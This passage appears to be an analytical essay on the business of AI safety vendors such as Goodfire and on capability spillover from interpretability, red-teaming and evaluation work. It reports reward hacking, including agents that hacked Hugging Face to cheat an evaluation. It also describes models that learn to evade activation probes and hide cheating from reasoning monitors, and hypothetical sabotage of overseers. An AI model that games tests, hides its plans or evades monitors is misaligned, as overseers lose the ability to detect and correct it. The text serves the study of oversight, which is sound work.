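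A start-up running out of money might have to grant exclusivity at the ordinary price. It would then be back to earning $15 million from a tool that cost $40 million.

The last two rows of the table suggest that founders will prefer techniques that are expensive to copy. A start-up can cover its costs with one customer if copying costs $100 million, but not even with five if a published paper cuts that to $10 million. Probes look easy to copy, because a lab already has the activations and mainly needs good examples to train its own. Gray Swan's records of attacks, which took thousands of competitors to produce, would be much harder to replace.

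An even split is only an assumption. A lab that can wait may get a better price than a start-up that has to pay salaries. But vendors can also have leverage over labs. If a lab builds its training process around an outside tool and would need $50 million to replace it, the vendor can demand up to that much when the contract comes up for renewal. A lab that expects this has a reason to build the tool itself or buy the vendor.

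### Studies of suppliers with few customers

Large customers can also influence research without bargaining over it. In *Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms* (1996), Christensen and Bower studied why leading disk-drive makers kept losing their position when smaller drives arrived. The companies usually had the technology. By 1985, engineers at Seagate had built more than 80 prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. But Seagate's main customers made desktop computers and wanted more storage in the existing 5.25-inch size, so managers shelved the smaller drive. The start-up Conner Peripherals sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers, and Seagate didn't ship its own until 1988.

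Christensen and Bower concluded that a company's customers effectively control where it invests, because managers move money and staff to projects that existing customers want. The companies that coped best set up separate units with customers of their own. By the same logic, a lab could lead a vendor to stop working on tests for deception, without telling it to, by repeatedly asking for something else.

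The disk-drive study examined one industry in detail, while later researchers have used data on thousands of American companies, which must disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue. *Customer-Base Concentration* (Patatoukas, 2012) found that suppliers with more concentrated customers had higher returns on their assets. They earned lower gross margins, as the bargaining example would predict, but spent less on selling and administration. *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle* (Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan, 2016) found that concentration is associated with lower profits early in a customer relationship and higher profits later. This is worrying for start-ups because all their customer relationships are new.

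The findings on innovation also conflict. *Friend or Foe* (Krolikowski and Yuan, 2017) found that American suppliers that depend on a few large customers tend to be more innovative. But *Buyer Power and Suppliers' Incentives to Innovate* (Köhler and Rammer, 2012), a study of German firms, found that suppliers facing powerful buyers were less likely to start research and development.

The difference may arise because a big customer gives a supplier knowledge as well as paying it a low price. In *Corporate Innovation Along the Supply Chain*, Chu, Tian and Wang (2019) studied cases where large customers moved their headquarters. Suppliers that ended up closer to a customer became more innovative, especially if the customer was innovative itself. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because a supplier doesn't usually decide where its customer moves.

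Frontier labs are among the most innovative customers, and they know how their models fail. A vendor may therefore learn more from one lab than from a hundred ordinary businesses, but it may also get a lower price. However, the statistical studies mostly cover established companies, and few of those companies' customers could copy a supplier's product as easily as a lab could copy a research method.

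### Goodfire's first two years

The interpretability company Goodfire has had to choose between labs and other customers since it started. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam founded it in June 2024 with Tom McGrath, who had started Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups, Ho had argued in an online essay six months earlier that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits and bring new money into AI safety.

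In August 2024, Goodfire, already a public benefit corporation, raised $7 million in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes tools that would help software developers debug AI models and steer their output.

Its first product, Ember, came out that December. Developers could use it to find and adjust concepts inside two open models from Meta. Contrary Research names the Japanese technology company Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early partners. It says several frontier-model developers also used Ember in internal evaluations, but doesn't name them.

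Ember's published prices couldn't have supported a large company. Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for the bigger model and capped each organisation at 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran Ember at the cap nonstop for a year would have used about 26 billion tokens and paid just under $50,000. Goodfire would have needed 20 such customers to earn about $1 million a year.

In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Goodfire also planned joint research with frontier model developers, so it seems to have seen labs as natural partners at the time.

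A customer that buys shares in its supplier can reduce the hold-up problem, because it loses money on those shares if it squeezes the supplier too hard. Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006) found in *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships* that trading relationships last longer when the customer owns part of the supplier. But Anthropic was one of several investors in Goodfire, and a small stake wouldn't change its incentives much.

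The partners Goodfire has named since then are mostly outside the labs. Many are scientific organisations, including the Mayo Clinic, the materials company Radical AI and the Arc Institute, which develops AI models of DNA. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) lists Prima Mente, a start-up with a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, as one of Goodfire's first customers. Microsoft is a partner too. It isn't clear how many of these organisations pay Goodfire, or how much.

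The $150 million round, led by B Capital, followed on February 5, 2026 and valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. In the announcement, Goodfire offered better ways to design models, as well as scientific discoveries from existing ones. It also said it wanted to work with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems".

That valuation is hard to justify with software subscriptions alone. Goodfire's Silico platform currently costs $1,000 a month per seat, so Goodfire would have to sell about 8,300 seats to bring in $100 million a year. It could earn the same from 100 research projects at $1 million each, but it would need a lot of scarce researchers to staff them.

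### "Terrible customers"

Goodfire's February funding round started an argument online about who its customers would be. McGrath, its chief scientist, said the company wouldn't work on self-improving superintelligence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, asked how Goodfire could keep that promise if it sold to the leading labs, since they openly pursue that goal. He also asked whether Goodfire didn't expect those labs to be among its main customers.

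McGrath thought this "highly unlikely" because, commercially, labs are "terrible customers". Any lab would want exclusivity, which makes each one close to a monopsony, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. That price would give the lab a strong reason to do the work itself, and interpretability is close to what labs already do well. The best techniques would also probably require major changes to how a lab trains its models. Goodfire could hardly make them without revealing its methods, and then the lab could manage without Goodfire.

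This closely matches the bargaining example, but McGrath adds that negotiating or delivering a sale can itself lower the cost of copying. If a technical demonstration cut that cost from $30 million to $10 million, the price under an even split would fall from $15 million to $5 million before the two sides signed a contract.

McGrath still wouldn't rule out selling to labs. Goodfire might want to offer them monitors that check a model while it runs, which McGrath considered almost certainly harmless. A good alignment technique is also useful only if somebody uses it when it matters, which probably means at a frontier lab. McGrath admitted to not having worked out how that would happen. So Goodfire's best commercial customers may not be the ones whose use of its tools would most improve safety.

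Habryka replied that labs were likely to use Goodfire's technology or partner with the company for a while, then buy it. He said a purchase would avoid most of the problems on McGrath's list, and that start-ups that planned to sell themselves to a frontier lab had done well in the past. He also doubted that the technique would be so hard to integrate. He had in mind a product that trains a model using signals from its internals, a controversial idea, and he thought a lab could add it in the later stages of training. He saw no other market big enough to explain how much money investors had put in.

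Economic theory mostly supports Habryka here. A lab that owns the start-up automatically has exclusive use of its methods, and neither side has to worry about copying or the next contract. Klein, Crawford and Alchian would predict this merger. McGrath had explained why labs would be bad customers, but that isn't a reason for them not to buy the company.

### OpenAI's approach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. The Information reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire as staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. In September, Goodfire published its probes for detecting reward hacking and used the Hugging Face attack as the opening example.

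The talks were about either an acquisition or a partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. In October, Cammarata had published a 26,000-word essay arguing that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers believed. One example was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken this as a sign of hopeless complexity, but Cammarata found that the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

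The essay thrilled some researchers but not others, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. OpenAI was considering paying more than $5 billion for a company whose most exciting idea may not work if the sceptics are right.

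On November 16, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its four embedded assessors. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main job is to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. This work is mostly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) comments that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI."

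OpenAI and Goodfire each announced the embedded work, but the acquisition talks and the $5 billion figure come from The Information's reporting, and "explored" could mean anything from an internal discussion to a detailed proposal. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another role. A company might also say that if it wanted a higher price or disliked the terms.

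Habryka predicted that a frontier lab would want to buy Goodfire, and within nine months OpenAI had considered doing so. He expected a partnership first and a purchase later. So far OpenAI has only formed a partnership with Goodfire, though that could still lead to a sale.

At least until November, McGrath was right that Goodfire could grow without labs as its main customers. One project for OpenAI doesn't make labs its main source of revenue, and McGrath had allowed for such work. But his reasons made a large deal with a lab sound less plausible than it turned out to be. OpenAI also avoided the integration problem by bringing Goodfire's people inside instead of installing an outside tool.

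McGrath's fear of copying remains untested. OpenAI's interpretability researchers will now see Goodfire's methods applied to their own models, which should make the methods easier to copy. But a company that could easily copy Goodfire's work would have little reason to consider paying $5 billion for it. OpenAI may have wanted researchers it couldn't replace, or wanted to keep them from competitors. It may also have been willing to pay to move faster after an alarming summer. If OpenAI ends the arrangement after the pilot and continues with similar tools of its own, that would support McGrath's view.

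### The labs' own researchers

Every frontier lab that might buy interpretability tools also competes with the companies selling them. Goodfire recruited much of its early team from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so these labs have employed people who can do the work and can try to hire them back.

Ideas move in both directions between labs and vendors. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which maps the steps a model takes to reach an answer. By June, Goodfire had tested it on a simple case where researchers already knew the mechanism. Anthropic also used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, without having to show an outside vendor the model's weights.

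Labs sometimes give their tools away. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of interpretability tools for its open Gemma 2 models. A free tool is even worse for a vendor than one that a lab could copy, because if all five labs in the bargaining example can download something just as good, none of them will pay.

A lab's in-house researchers can test a vendor's method on their own models and understand the results, while ordinary businesses struggle to tell a good safety tool from a bad one. A vendor with a better method therefore has a better chance of proving it to a lab than to a bank, but the lab's researchers can also copy it.

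In-house researchers can't provide an outsider's opinion, although labs could get one from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Such a deal could take some work away from independent testers. But the two companies compete fiercely, and each would have good reason to limit what the other could see.

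### How vendors find other buyers

Vendors can depend less on any one lab by selling to businesses, scientists or several labs at once, and each choice changes what they build.

Businesses want tools their own engineers can use without help from an interpretability researcher. Goodfire developed Silico from an internal tool, and the software now automates much of the work its researchers used to do by hand. The research firm Verdantix notes that individual researchers can download Silico to a Mac, while larger customers can run it on their own infrastructure, with consulting support available. Running the software themselves lets customers keep their models private.

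Businesses also care about running costs. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises a method that costs about 90 times less per intervention than having a language model judge the output. Contrary Research describes a competing start-up, Wisent, whose filters read a model's activations, need only small datasets and can be in use within minutes. In exchange, Wisent gives up some depth of understanding. Cheap activation monitors could be very useful to labs too, but a business that wants fewer made-up answers doesn't need the slower work of explaining why a model would deceive someone.

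Scientists are more interested in depth, because they hope a model has learned something they don't know. Goodfire found that Prima Mente's model relied mainly on the length of DNA fragments in the blood, which the scientific literature hadn't linked to Alzheimer's. With the Arc Institute, Goodfire looked for concepts inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and compared them with features of the genome that biologists had already mapped, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches.

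This work has a big advantage over research on deception, because biologists can check many of the answers by looking up a known gene or running an experiment. Nobody has a reliable list of a language model's true intentions. Scientific customers therefore help a vendor learn whether its methods find real structure, but they give it much less practice with models that might be hiding something.

A vendor that sells to several labs needs a product that works on all of their models. This favours text-based tests and attacks, which is one reason Gray Swan can serve so many developers. Selling to several labs also favours services where each lab benefits from the supplier's work with the others, such as when an attack discovered on one model also works on another. Deep analysis of model internals is harder to provide to several labs, because the researchers must get to know each model in detail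 and each lab will worry about what they might pass on to its competitors.

Embedded work may make this worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. People with that much knowledge of unreleased models can't move straight from OpenAI to Anthropic. If a vendor needs a separate team for each lab, serving five labs costs nearly five times as much as serving one, and the advantage of having several buyers shrinks. In the bargaining example, a separate $10 million team for each lab would take $50 million of the $75 million in revenue, and the start-up would lose $15 million instead of making $35 million.

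Open models can partly reduce vendors' dependence on the frontier labs. In February 2026 Goodfire described how it had collected activations from a model with a trillion parameters (weights), roughly the scale of a frontier system. In September, the non-profit institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used the institute's models, whose training data is public, to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and test fixes. A vendor can develop a method this way without any lab's permission and then offer it to all of them. But it still needs access from at least one lab to test whether the method works on closed models.

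## When a safety tool also makes models more capable

The businesses and scientists who buy interpretability tools usually want a better model as well as a safer one, so vendors have good reason to offer both, which leads to capability spillover.

Spillover can happen in three ways. A safety tool can improve the model itself, for example by finding a fault that the developer then fixes. It can also make the model easier to sell without changing it. For example, a bank that feared leaks will use a chatbot once a guardrail keeps account numbers out of the chatbot's replies. Finally, a developer can reuse the tool in training, by using a test as practice material or a detector's output as a reward.

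None of this is bad in itself. A model that makes up fewer facts is more useful and also does less damage. The worry is that more capable and more profitable models will speed up the development of dangerous ones that nobody yet knows how to control.

### The precedent of human feedback

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two of a system's outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

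OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train the original GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method, so a technique from safety research helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

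Researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a model safe. If an ordinary model scores 80 and a safe one built for the same money scores 76, the tax is four points. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models got worse at some standard tests, such as translation, and they reduced this tax by mixing some of the original training text back in.

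The alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that a safety technique improves a model's performance. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made small models worse at standard tests but improved larger ones on some of them. Labs will adopt such a technique without pressure from regulators or staff, which solves the problem that nobody pays for safety. But a lab that cared only about profit would adopt it too, because it also makes AI more capable.

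In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that RLHF had sped up AI only modestly, since developers would soon have found another way to make language models useful, and that holding it back might have led to a more sudden jump in capabilities later. His argument is plausible but untestable, and one could defend almost any single contribution to a fast-moving field the same way.

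### How researchers read and steer a model

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, represents every token in a message as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Each number contributes to many concepts, so no single number represents the concept "phone number".

A sparse autoencoder separates these lists into features, patterns that mostly correspond to something a person can name. Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. An encoder turns each list *h* into a much longer list *z* and keeps only its few largest entries. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original from those few:

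*z* = TopK(*W*enc *h*), *ĥ* = *W*dec *z*

Training adjusts the two matrices, *W*enc and *W*dec, to minimize the difference between *h* and *ĥ*. Because only a few entries of *z* can be active at a time, each tends to respond to a pattern that recurs in the text. Researchers or another language model then label each entry after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

Suppose the activations were just two numbers and the model used three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The list (3, 4) could mean 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or 5 × (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder limited to one pattern has to find the second, simpler description. A model can store three concepts in two numbers this way if the concepts rarely come up together.

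A probe detects one property instead of listing features. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. A probe must be trained on labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder needs only text. Researchers can combine the two by training a probe on the autoencoder's features instead of raw activations.

Both methods give researchers a direction *d*, either a feature's pattern or a probe's weights, that they can use to steer the model. While the model is running, they add a multiple of *d* to its activations *h*: *h*′ = *h* + *αd*, where *α* is the strength. A negative *α* suppresses the property.

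Steering a model too hard produces gibberish. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, explained why in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle, so steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the middle, where there is no day. Balsam says using steering as a solution is "cheating", because it shows that a feature matters without repairing the model.

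Steering can still locate a fault. Transluce had collected strange answers from language models. In one case, models consistently said that a person who has had four drinks should drive home when everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a single neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Increasing its activity corrected the answer and, according to Balsam, had no other effects. The change made the model both safer and better at reasoning, and it would be hard to sell one improvement without the other.

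### Goodfire from Ember to Silico

McGrath's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (2024) describes Goodfire's first public tool, which let people adjust features in Meta's Llama 3. Three months later, Goodfire launched Ember and invited researchers to use it to speed up alignment work. One demonstration detected a jailbreak pattern and turned up the model's refusal feature. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath named auditing and red teaming among the most promising uses. But the launch also included a classifier that judged the tone of financial text from just three features and was right 75% of the time, so Goodfire had commercial uses in mind from the start.

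Goodfire's pitch had broadened by July 2025. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, chief executive Eric Ho listed debugging, editing and scientific discovery alongside auditing, and wrote that the work "isn't just about making AI safer".

Rakuten wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agents before processing them further, but didn't want to train a detector on real customers' data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the solution. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs on each message alongside the main model. A sparse autoencoder turns Llama's activations into 32,768 possible features, and a classifier uses them to mark each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire trained the classifier entirely on invented messages.

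The detector scored 96% on a measure that combines the share of personal information it found with the share of its flags that were correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when it was just asked to find the information. Larger models asked to do the same could match the detector, but GPT-5 Mini cost ten times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

However, Goodfire also tried a much simpler approach, fine-tuning a smaller language model for the task. That model found exactly as many items with the correct boundaries as the probe did, and it did better when partial matches also counted. Goodfire concedes that some customers should choose fine-tuning, but a company already running one probe can add others at very little cost, for instance when a new privacy rule comes in. Rakuten deployed the detector, which made its agents safer to offer to customers without making the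 underlying model any more capable.

Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease, published in January 2026, has even less to do with frontier AI. Goodfire found that Prima Mente's model relied on the length of DNA fragments, which gave scientists a new possible sign of the disease to investigate. The finding might also help Prima Mente build a better model of DNA in the blood, but that does little to speed up the development of a dangerous general model.

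Goodfire retired Ember's demonstration interface and API in February 2026, according to AI Engineer. Its current platform, Silico, is mainly for people who want to improve a model. Goodfire offers to find faults such as undertraining and to help models generalise further from the same amount of data or less. In one project, Goodfire used the internals of a materials-design model to give that model feedback, and got about 30% more viable candidates.

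The uses that Balsam described to The Cognitive Revolution include both safety and capabilities work. During a one-day internal event, staff built classifiers for biological risks and guardrails against hacking, but also removed half the parameters of some models without reducing their performance. Two other uses are clearly capabilities work. A customer edited a model's weights to rescue a training run in which every answer had begun with the same token, and Prime Intellect, which develops open models, is using Silico to automate post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

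Resect AI came to a similar product from the opposite direction. According to SiliconANGLE, it first tried to build a better model, then switched to tools that work inside existing ones. It describes its NeuroWave products as a polygraph for neural networks. GeekWire reports that Resect launched in 2026 with $25 million to catch hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, while the model is still answering. The software also keeps an audit trail for compliance staff. Resect is targeting publishing, finance, healthcare, research and education, where a made-up fact can be expensive.

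GeekWire's article gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how well the software works. Resect began with capabilities and Goodfire with safety research, but both ended up selling protection against hallucinations. Businesses notice made-up facts and will pay to get rid of them. Meeting that demand makes AI easier to sell, and it also funds methods that could one day detect more serious problems than factual errors.

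### Using a model's internals to train it

Goodfire's most controversial plan, which it calls intentional design, is to use interpretability during training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, and find out what the model has learned only afterwards.

McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Each training step produces a gradient, which specifies how to change the weights. By comparing the gradient with a sparse autoencoder's features, researchers can see that the step would strengthen "pirate" as well as "arithmetic". The developer could then keep only the arithmetic.

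Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because training on the data still reinforces pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath therefore wants methods that make the desired behaviour the easiest thing for the model to learn, so that they don't "fight backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient).

McGrath expects intentional design to help align models and to let them learn more from each example. Here the capability gain is one of the aims. A lab that could teach a model the same skill with a tenth of the data would save a lot of money, whether or not it cared about safety.

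Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested one version of the idea at Goodfire. They tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or made up. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates the chance that each is false.

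When a claim looks false, Gemma has to keep, withdraw or correct it. Further probes score how well it does this, and the reward in reinforcement learning is that score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. These probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model in training.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced, 10 disappeared because training had made Gemma more accurate, and 35 because corrections inserted into an answer made Gemma more careful in the rest of it. Gemma successfully corrected or withdrew another 13. Reaching the full 58% required Gemma to write 32 versions of each correction, with the probes used to select the best.

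Much of this improvement didn't depend on the training, because the original Gemma hallucinated about 31% less with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. The monitor also missed 44% of the false claims. Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the results, so any consistent mistakes it makes would appear in both, although the researchers also checked examples by hand.

Without inserted corrections, Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so its improvement didn't come from saying less. Its general abilities hardly changed. Its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rose from 26.3 to 27.3 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

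The method's cost may matter more than any of these scores. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer cheaply, as in mathematics and programming. A cheap reward for tasks that a computer can't easily check would be valuable to any lab. Prasad and colleagues suggest using their method to make models flatter users less, but also to make them write less wordy code.

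### Does training on a detector break it?

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and a probe catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model with a reward for avoiding the probe's alarms, and afterwards the probe raises only nine. The model may now cheat only ten times, with the probe still catching nine in ten cases, or it may still cheat 100 times, with 91 cases going undetected. The developer sees nine alarms either way, and can tell the difference only with another detector that wasn't used in the training.

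This is why the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on a monitoring signal "the most forbidden technique". Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as a final, independent check on a model that behaves well in every ordinary test. If developers have trained the model to score well on interpretability tools, a clean result is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Habryka, who had questioned McGrath about Goodfire's customers, expected the company's approach to make interpretability harder overall.

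Models can learn to evade detectors. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz raised two earlier results with McGrath and Balsam. In the first, a study that Luke Bailey, Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons worked on, models learned to avoid many kinds of detectors that read activations. In the second, from 2025, OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. The cheating fell at first and then came back, but the model no longer wrote its plans down.

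Google later got a similar result by accident. Its *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like progress, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result shows that a drop in detected problems can mislead a developer. It doesn't show whether probes would fail in the same way, because a model controls its written reasoning more directly than its activations.

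Goodfire's answer is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. If the reward came from a probe on the model in training, and the gradient passed through that probe, the model could learn very quickly to change its activations so that the probe misses them. McGrath calls training this way an "extremely bad idea". With a frozen copy, the model can change the reward only by writing different text, and the reward is a single number that doesn't show which activations to change. In this experiment, telling fewer falsehoods was easier for the model than finding text that fooled the probe, and the probes still worked on the trained model.

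McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that a study by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, came out days later with the same main findings. Sending the gradient through the probe failed immediately, and a poor probe put little pressure on the model to change its behaviour. FAR.AI also found set-ups in which the model learned to hide. At Goodfire, too much training made the model incoherent before it learned to fool the probe, so the researchers stopped there.

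The experiment was also unusually easy to check. Gemini could look up whether a claim was true, so the researchers would have noticed if Gemma had merely learned to fool the probe. Researchers can't look up whether a model is sincere, so the success with hallucinations is weak evidence that the same method would be safe for deception. Balsam advises against using it for deception for now.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the critics are trying to rule out research before anyone knows the answer. All training rewards an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Developers already reward good behaviour and then test for it, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why they couldn't do the same with a model's internals. The reward models in RLHF are much like probes, since they read a score from a model's final layer. Interpretability includes many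 techniques, and some might survive training that breaks others.

Nanda does worry about some versions, especially ones that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so. Each time the model learns to evade the probe, the retrained probe detects the property again. After enough rounds, the model may represent the property in a way that no probe can read. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be the final check that critics want to protect.

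Critics replied that labs won't wait for this research. If a technique reduces cheating and makes a model more useful, a lab will probably use it unless somebody has proved that it causes hiding. Nanda thought the complexity of frontier training would discourage labs, but another researcher estimated that adding such a probe would take a few days. The disagreement is therefore partly about how labs behave. The case for more of this research is stronger if labs can be trusted to wait for the evidence, because otherwise any success could lead them to adopt a technique that causes hiding.

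McGrath accepts much of the criticism. He would endorse using the technique in a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. Goodfire's essay suggests using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, for training and keeping slower, more powerful ones for testing. But McGrath admits that if all the tools depend on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, a model that evades one may evade them all. He would also want evidence that auditors do at least as well after such training as before in auditing games, where one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it.

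Goodfire has one commercial reason to keep models readable. It also sells guardrails that depend on probes, so, as Balsam pointed out, making models unreadable would destroy part of its own product. But guardrail customers would notice only if a detector they use failed, such as one for private data. No customer currently pays for a detector of scheming, so nobody would complain if it stopped working.

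Secrecy makes outside checks harder. McGrath said in March that Goodfire was holding back some results, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it could abandon the work if it proved dangerous. Balsam said in the later interview with The Cognitive Revolution that the company had published nearly all its research. By then, Goodfire had tried these reward methods on models with up to a trillion parameters, and the models sometimes evaded the probe. Balsam thinks developers must learn to shape training anyway, because monitoring won't be enough if future models keep learning after their release.

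Goodfire's researchers are now due to monitor and debug training runs inside OpenAI. This work doesn't require using a probe as a reward, but once a probe has found a problem during training, an obvious next step is to reward the model for no longer triggering the probe. The people best able to judge the risk of doing that would be working for the vendor.

### Tests that become training tasks

Companies that write evaluations face a simpler version of the same problem. A test for an AI agent consists of a task, a simulated computer to do it on, and a program that scores the result. Reinforcement learning needs the same parts, which the industry calls an environment, so a company that can write good tests can also sell training material. Labs have far more money for training than for testing. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion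 on environments within a year.

Some companies already sell training data to AI developers and also help build tests of what models can do. Scale AI helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data for labs, publishes an index of how well models do professional work. Neither company has to sell its test questions to profit from the test, because labs can see from the public results what their models can't do and buy training data for those skills from the same company.

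Selling the test itself would ruin it as a measure of what models can do, because labs could train on its tasks. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and a model can do 40% of them. A lab buys 300 of the tasks and trains the model on them until it solves 95%. The training also raises the model's score on the other 200 to 45%. Its overall score is now (285 + 90) ÷ 500 = 75%, although it can do only about 45% of tasks that it hasn't practised.

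The sale can still benefit both companies. If the tasks cost $1 million to write and the lab pays $3 million, the vendor can write a new set and have $2 million left. The sale hurts customers, regulators and researchers who keep relying on the old score.

Training a model on a safety test's scenarios could inflate its score and hide a danger. Suppose a model sabotages its overseers in 10% of the situations where it has the chance. After the training, it does so in 1% of the test's scenarios and 8% of other situations. A regulator who sees only the test results would conclude that the problem had nearly gone. The training may also have taught the model to recognise tests.

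Training on safety tasks is sometimes worthwhile. A lab that trains its model to resist known attacks protects its users from those attacks, but it needs new attacks to measure how much the model has improved in general. A red-teaming company with a steady supply of new attacks, such as Gray Swan with its thousands of contestants, can sell last month's attacks for training and keep this month's for testing. An evaluation company with a fixed set of carefully written scenarios has to choose between selling them for training and keeping them for testing. Hobbhahn warned that labs may pay safety evaluators more for training environments, which would encourage them to sell for training.

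### Safetywashing

Even a safety test that no one has altered can measure capability instead of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues studied this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as progress in safety. For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then calculated how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

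Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, each had a correlation of around 0.8 with model capability. A developer could raise its score on either just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on other tests. The correlation was about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful behaviour in text adventures, and even more negative for a test of whether models lack knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models grow.

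The models in that study are now very old, and correlations can change. A test with a high correlation can still be useful, since people benefit if more capable models give fewer false answers. But a high correlation means the property probably needs less special effort, and a vendor shouldn't get credit for an improvement that the next model would have brought anyway.

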